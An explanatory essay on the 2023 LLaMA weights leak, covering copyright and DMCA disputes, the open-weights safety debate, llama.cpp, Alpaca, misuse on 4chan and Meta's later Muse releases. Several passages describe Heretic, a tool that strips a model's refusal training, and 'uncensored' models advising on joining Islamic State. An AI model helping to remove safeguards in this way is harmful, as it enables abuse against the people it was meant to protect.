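If copyright didn't cover the weights, Meta could turn to contract law. Approved researchers had accepted a licence, so one who passed the weights on may have broken it. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Presser got the files from a torrent, and llama-dl's users got them from Presser, without agreeing to the licence.

Another obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that contract claims generally survive because, unlike copyright claims, they depend on a promise. Henderson and Lemley find that some courts have since become less willing to allow them, especially when a company uses a contract to create something like a copyright where none exists. A complaint that somebody copied and shared the weights would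 come very close to doing that.

Trade secret law fits the leak itself better. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it can apply to people who knowingly receive stolen secrets. Presser knew that the weights had leaked. But Meta was sending them to outside researchers, at least one of whom reported very light vetting, and by 20 March anyone could download them. Meta would have found it hard to persuade a court that they were still secret.

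Neither alternative could have justified the notice to GitHub, because GitHub accepts DMCA notices only for copyright complaints. OpSec's letter therefore depended on Meta having a copyright.

### Training on other people's books

*Kadrey v. Meta*, the best-known copyright case about LLaMA, concerns a different question. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other writers sued Meta for copying their books to train the model. They also claimed that LLaMA itself was a "derivative work", meaning an adaptation of their books (Knowing Machines, *Kadrey v. Meta*). Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that claim as "nonsensical" in November 2023 (quoted in Willison 2023).

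On 25 June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim too. In the narrow ruling, which the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman quotes at length, he found Meta's use of the books "highly transformative". The thirteen authors therefore needed strong evidence of harm to their market, but they had presented no meaningful evidence that the model would dilute it. Two days later Chhabria rejected a DMCA claim, which was about removing copyright information from the books, not about takedown notices.

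Chhabria had to decide whether Meta had wronged the authors, not who owned the weights. Meta could win on fair use and still have no copyright in the model. Plagiarism Today relays a common complaint about the irony of Meta training on other people's work without permission and then asserting copyright in the result. The irony is greater because the target of the notice had compiled some of the training data, but the two positions don't strictly contradict each other.

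*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* considers whether weights are a compressed copy of the training data. If they are, any copyright in the data carries over to the weights. Meta could use that to claim protection for its collection of data, but writers whose books are in it could use the same argument against Meta. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute doesn't settle whether weights are a copy of the works used in training. Much depends on whether someone can reliably extract the text from the weights.

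The dispute over training continues. *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026) describes a new case in which large publishing houses and the novelist Scott Turow accuse Meta of using pirated works. The case focuses on harm to their market, for which authors who sued earlier had not provided enough evidence.

### The notice to Heretic

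Meta and other developers have continued to send notices about models. In about February 2025, Hugging Face employee pierric told a repository's owners in *Legal issue(s)* that the company Slingshot AI had sent a DMCA notice about the repository. pierric invited them to send a counter-notice if they disagreed.

In May 2026, Heretic, a free program that removes a language model's trained tendency to refuse requests, also received a legal notice. The project's statement survives in summaries. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the notice came from a company representing Meta, and the project responded by "recanting" its derivatives of Llama and removing them from every weight repository it controlled. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account and adds that the notice arrived by email.

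The statement was clearly sarcastic. Its author signed it as "Chief Heretic" and promised that AI would remain under the control of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reported the promise as sincere.

Neither summary gives the legal basis of Meta's complaint, which could be quite different from the one in 2023. Meta now lets people modify Llama if they accept a licence. In the licence for Llama 3.2, Meta claims ownership of the original materials but agrees that users own the modifications they make. Meta could accuse Heretic of breaking the licence terms, which it couldn't do with Presser because he had never accepted a licence. If Meta was relying on copyright, it would face the same doubts about authorship as in 2023.

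Heretic didn't contest the notice. It copied its code to Codeberg, a host in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider.

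## The dispute over open weights and what happened afterwards

Meta's legal notices concerned who owned the weights, but most of the argument in March 2023 was about whether it was safe for everyone to have them.

### What people wanted and expected

The argument started before the leak. On the day Meta announced LLaMA, a user opened a public thread (issue 5) in the model's repository to ask for public weights on behalf of hobbyists who write fiction with language models. Meta had already let anyone download OPT-66B, an older model about as large as the biggest LLaMA. The user proposed that Meta release at least the LLaMA models that were no better than OPT-66B, and argued that bad actors would gain nothing because they could already rent machines to run larger models.

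The proposal was careful, but given how well the 13B model did against GPT-3, probably only the 7B model could have qualified for open release, if that.

In issue 13, opened the next day, a user complained that Meta's form unfairly shut out independent researchers and people from countries without big institutions. The user argued that it would have excluded Einstein, who worked in a patent office, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who dropped out of university. The user's third example was Isaac Newton, but he was a Cambridge professor. Presser gave much the same reason for llama-dl about a week later.

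The person who opened issue 94 argued, much as Presser did, that holding the weights back was pointless once the torrent was out, and that the form just pushed honest people towards the torrent. This is partly right, but an official release would still have added users, since some companies and universities would hesitate to use leaked files.

On the other side, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", as The Verge reported. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) also warned of romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation. But he was thrilled too. In the same article, he called ChristopherKing42's pull request "a totally cyberpunk move" and argued that language models are too important for a few companies to control.

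Matthew Di Ferrante, who had checked that the leaked files were genuine, agreed about the companies and thought open models were a net good because they prevented a monopoly. Other researchers hoped that outside scrutiny would make AI safer. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) summarises their argument that more people would test the models and find their flaws and biases. Those findings would help Meta with its next model, but they couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded.

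Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan knew of no documented wave of malicious use, but they defined malicious use narrowly. According to The Verge, they left out students cheating with ChatGPT and websites overrun by AI spam, because the people responsible didn't intend harm. Under a broader definition that included AI spam, there were already examples.

Meta kept its policy. A few days after its release strategy had allowed the weights to leak, Meta told Vice that the strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". That is an odd thing to believe unless Meta had been prepared for a leak.

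### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg about the "leak", a word it put in quotation marks. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, and ranking member, Josh Hawley, thought Meta should have known the weights would spread. They conceded that open models help outsiders find vulnerabilities and stop a few firms from dominating AI. But they argued that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, and can never stop bad actors from using weights it has released.

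The letter's evidence of harm is thin. Its main example is that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused to. LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. Even if Meta had added refusals, people with the weights could have removed them with further training. The senators also say that people had used ChatGPT for phishing and financial fraud, so its refusals can't have been much of an obstacle.

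The only real-world misuse of LLaMA they mention is people automating their Tinder conversations. They also get a statistic wrong, writing that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time", when the headline in their footnote is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

They asked better questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. They also wanted any DMCA takedown notices, which would have included the one about llama-dl. The answers would have explained much that is still unknown about the release.

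The deadline was 15 June, and no public reply has turned up. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, a technology news site, but told staff that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach". The following week VentureBeat covered a report that Meta planned to make LLaMA available for commercial use.

### LLaMA on a laptop

On 8 March, The Verge described hardware as one of the main barriers to using LLaMA. Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which ran the smaller models on an ordinary MacBook.

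It did this by quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. Meta's files used 16 bits per weight and llama.cpp used four, which allow only 16 different values. To reduce the rounding error, the program divided the weights into small blocks and gave each block its own scale, s. It then stored each weight w as a whole number q, chosen so that s × q was as close to w as possible. At half a byte each, seven billion weights take up 3.5 gigabytes. The scales bring the total to about 4 gigabytes, compared with 13 for Meta's files.

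Willison had the 13B model running on a laptop by the next morning. Within three days other people had run the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and on a Pixel 6 phone. Both were too slow to be practical. The Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone 26, so a 100-token paragraph would take about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone.

llama.cpp itself was not a stunt. It now runs many other companies' models, most of the popular programs for using AI at home depend on it, and by May 2026 more than 109,000 GitHub users had starred it.

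The leak deserves some of the credit, since few people would have wanted a program for running a model they couldn't get. But Gerganov had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech recognition model. Gerganov or somebody else would probably have done the same for the next good language model with open weights.

### Alpaca

LLaMA was awkward to use because it continued a text instead of answering a question. On 13 March a Stanford group published a cheap fix, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to generate 52,000 more like them for less than $500. Then they fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA model, continuing its training on the generated examples. This took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

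The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

This was a striking result for $600, but it's easy to read too much into it. With 179 comparisons, the score is compatible with people preferring Alpaca from about 43% to 58% of the time. The judges had built Alpaca themselves, and they looked only at single answers, not at conversations. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003, and it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. The $600 doesn't include the cost of training LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the group's professors, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

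The group took its public demo down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The code and data stayed up, and by early April more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the repository.

The Stanford group that made Alpaca probably didn't need the leak, though people often list Alpaca among its results. They were academics, the people Meta's form was for, and they asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of their own. The leak mattered more afterwards, because Taori and colleagues had published a recipe based on LLaMA, and the torrent and llama-dl let people without Meta's approval follow it too.

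Presser had expected an open equivalent of ChatGPT within two years at most, and it took about four months. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions trained with human feedback, and allowed most businesses to use them. It's unclear whether the leak influenced this. Meta may have liked what outsiders did with LLaMA, or may have been planning an open release all along, as its earlier release of OPT-66B would suggest.

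### Documented misuse of LLaMA

The best-documented misuse happened on 4chan, where the leak began. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) describes how, within two weeks of the leak, users there were sharing setup guides and posting screenshots of customised chatbots. Some of the chatbots produced antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others played caricatures of a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, or wrote extremely violent sexual stories.

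The screenshots are good evidence that people made this material and enjoyed it, but weaker evidence about LLaMA, because some of the chatbots came from Character.AI, a commercial website, and a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text. Siegel worries that such chatbots will radicalise people, which is possible, but gives no example of this happening. Siegel is also wrong that the models get better at producing violent stories with use, because a downloaded model's weights don't change unless its user trains it further.

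In Siegel's more worrying example, people later worked together to build a set of "uncensored" models, which would give advice on joining Islamic State.

None of this looks much like the wave of fraud that Ladish predicted, though such a wave might have been hard to detect. Someone who receives a phishing email can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, and a scammer who runs LLaMA at home leaves no records with a company.

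### Marginal risk

A fair judgement of the leak would look at its marginal risk, meaning the harm it made possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If H is the total harm, the marginal risk is

H(weights public) − H(weights restricted),

with everything else the same in both cases. A scam that someone wrote with LLaMA but would otherwise have written with ChatGPT adds nothing to this difference.

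Two of the experts who criticised the senators' letter in VentureBeat argued along these lines. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, said that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper methods. That's convincing for bulk spam, but Ladish had predicted personalised messages, which take a person time to write and a model almost none. (Prakash also ran a company that was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, and so had an interest in the answer.)

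Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, pointed out that LLaMA was smaller than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. Size is a poor measure here, because LLaMA was designed to do more with fewer parameters. Manning argued more convincingly that LLaMA hadn't made much difference to how far such models spread, because a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters that he considered even better. If he is right, the leak mostly brought the spread of such models forward by about three months.

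Comparing fraud before and after March 2023 can't isolate the effect of the leak. GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot came out in the same month, as The Stanford Daily noted, and ChatGPT was only a few months old. Any increase in fraud could be due to those, to later open models, or to something unrelated to AI. Losses to AI voice scams are even less informative about LLaMA, because it produced only text. A scammer would need a separate program to clone a voice, and the figures would cover scams using closed models as well as open ones.

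The effect of llama-dl would be even harder to find. It would have to be measured against a world where the torrent existed but Presser's script didn't, and no crime statistics are fine enough to show the difference. The benefits are hard to measure for the same reason. Nobody can observe a world without the leak to find out how much of llama.cpp's success was due to it.

The senators didn't mention biological weapons, and LLaMA was probably too weak to provide much help with them beyond what a textbook would. For more capable models, a few years without a catastrophe is decent evidence against frequent disasters but poor evidence against occasional ones. If catastrophes happened at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be e^(−rt). About 3.75 years have passed since the leak, so at a rate of one catastrophe every four years, there would be a 39% chance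 of having seen none so far.

### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Meta kept publishing the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The model ran only on Meta's servers, and was available in Meta's own apps and in a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which anyone could buy access to. The release was also more restrictive than that of LLaMA in 2023, when approved researchers received the weights. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it hoped to open-source future versions.

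In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a computer with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). On 15 October it released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, more than 12 times that of the largest LLaMA. Only 42 billion of them are active at a time, so it needs less arithmetic per token than LLaMA 65B did, and Meta advertises it for high-end Mac desktops. But even at four bits per weight, it would take up about 408 gigabytes.

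Zuckerberg's current argument for open weights is mostly about China. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that when Muse Glimmer came out, he called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) also presents Muse Spark Open as a competitor to Chinese models.

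This implies a marginal-risk argument, whether or not Zuckerberg intends it. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which suggests there was a better foreign one. If attackers could already download something stronger, Meta's release gave them little. But whoever publishes the strongest model can't use this excuse. It also works less well when everybody uses it, because releases that are each only slightly better than the last can add up to an enormous increase in capability over a few years.

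### "Not there yet" in late 2026

Nothing known about LLaMA contradicts Presser's claim that "we're not there yet". The documented misuse was ugly, but people could have done much of it with other tools, and the model was soon obsolete.

LLaMA's record is not much use for judging the models of 2026, for the same reason that GPT-2's was not much use for judging LLaMA. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the estimate is right, a company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking gives defenders about half a year to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model.

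Supporters of open weights can reply that defenders can download the model too, and that the estimate measures ability rather than actual attacks. Criminals who can already trick a closed model into helping them would gain less from an open one. Supporters of restriction can repeat the senators' 2023 point that nobody can update or withdraw a model once its weights are out. That argument is stronger now than it was then because newer models could do more damage.

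In 2023, Presser could say "not there yet" and leave the problem for some time in the next decade. Open-weight models now lag the best closed ones by six or seven months, so anyone who thinks the best closed models are already dangerous hackers should expect open-weight models to reach the same level by about the middle of 2027.
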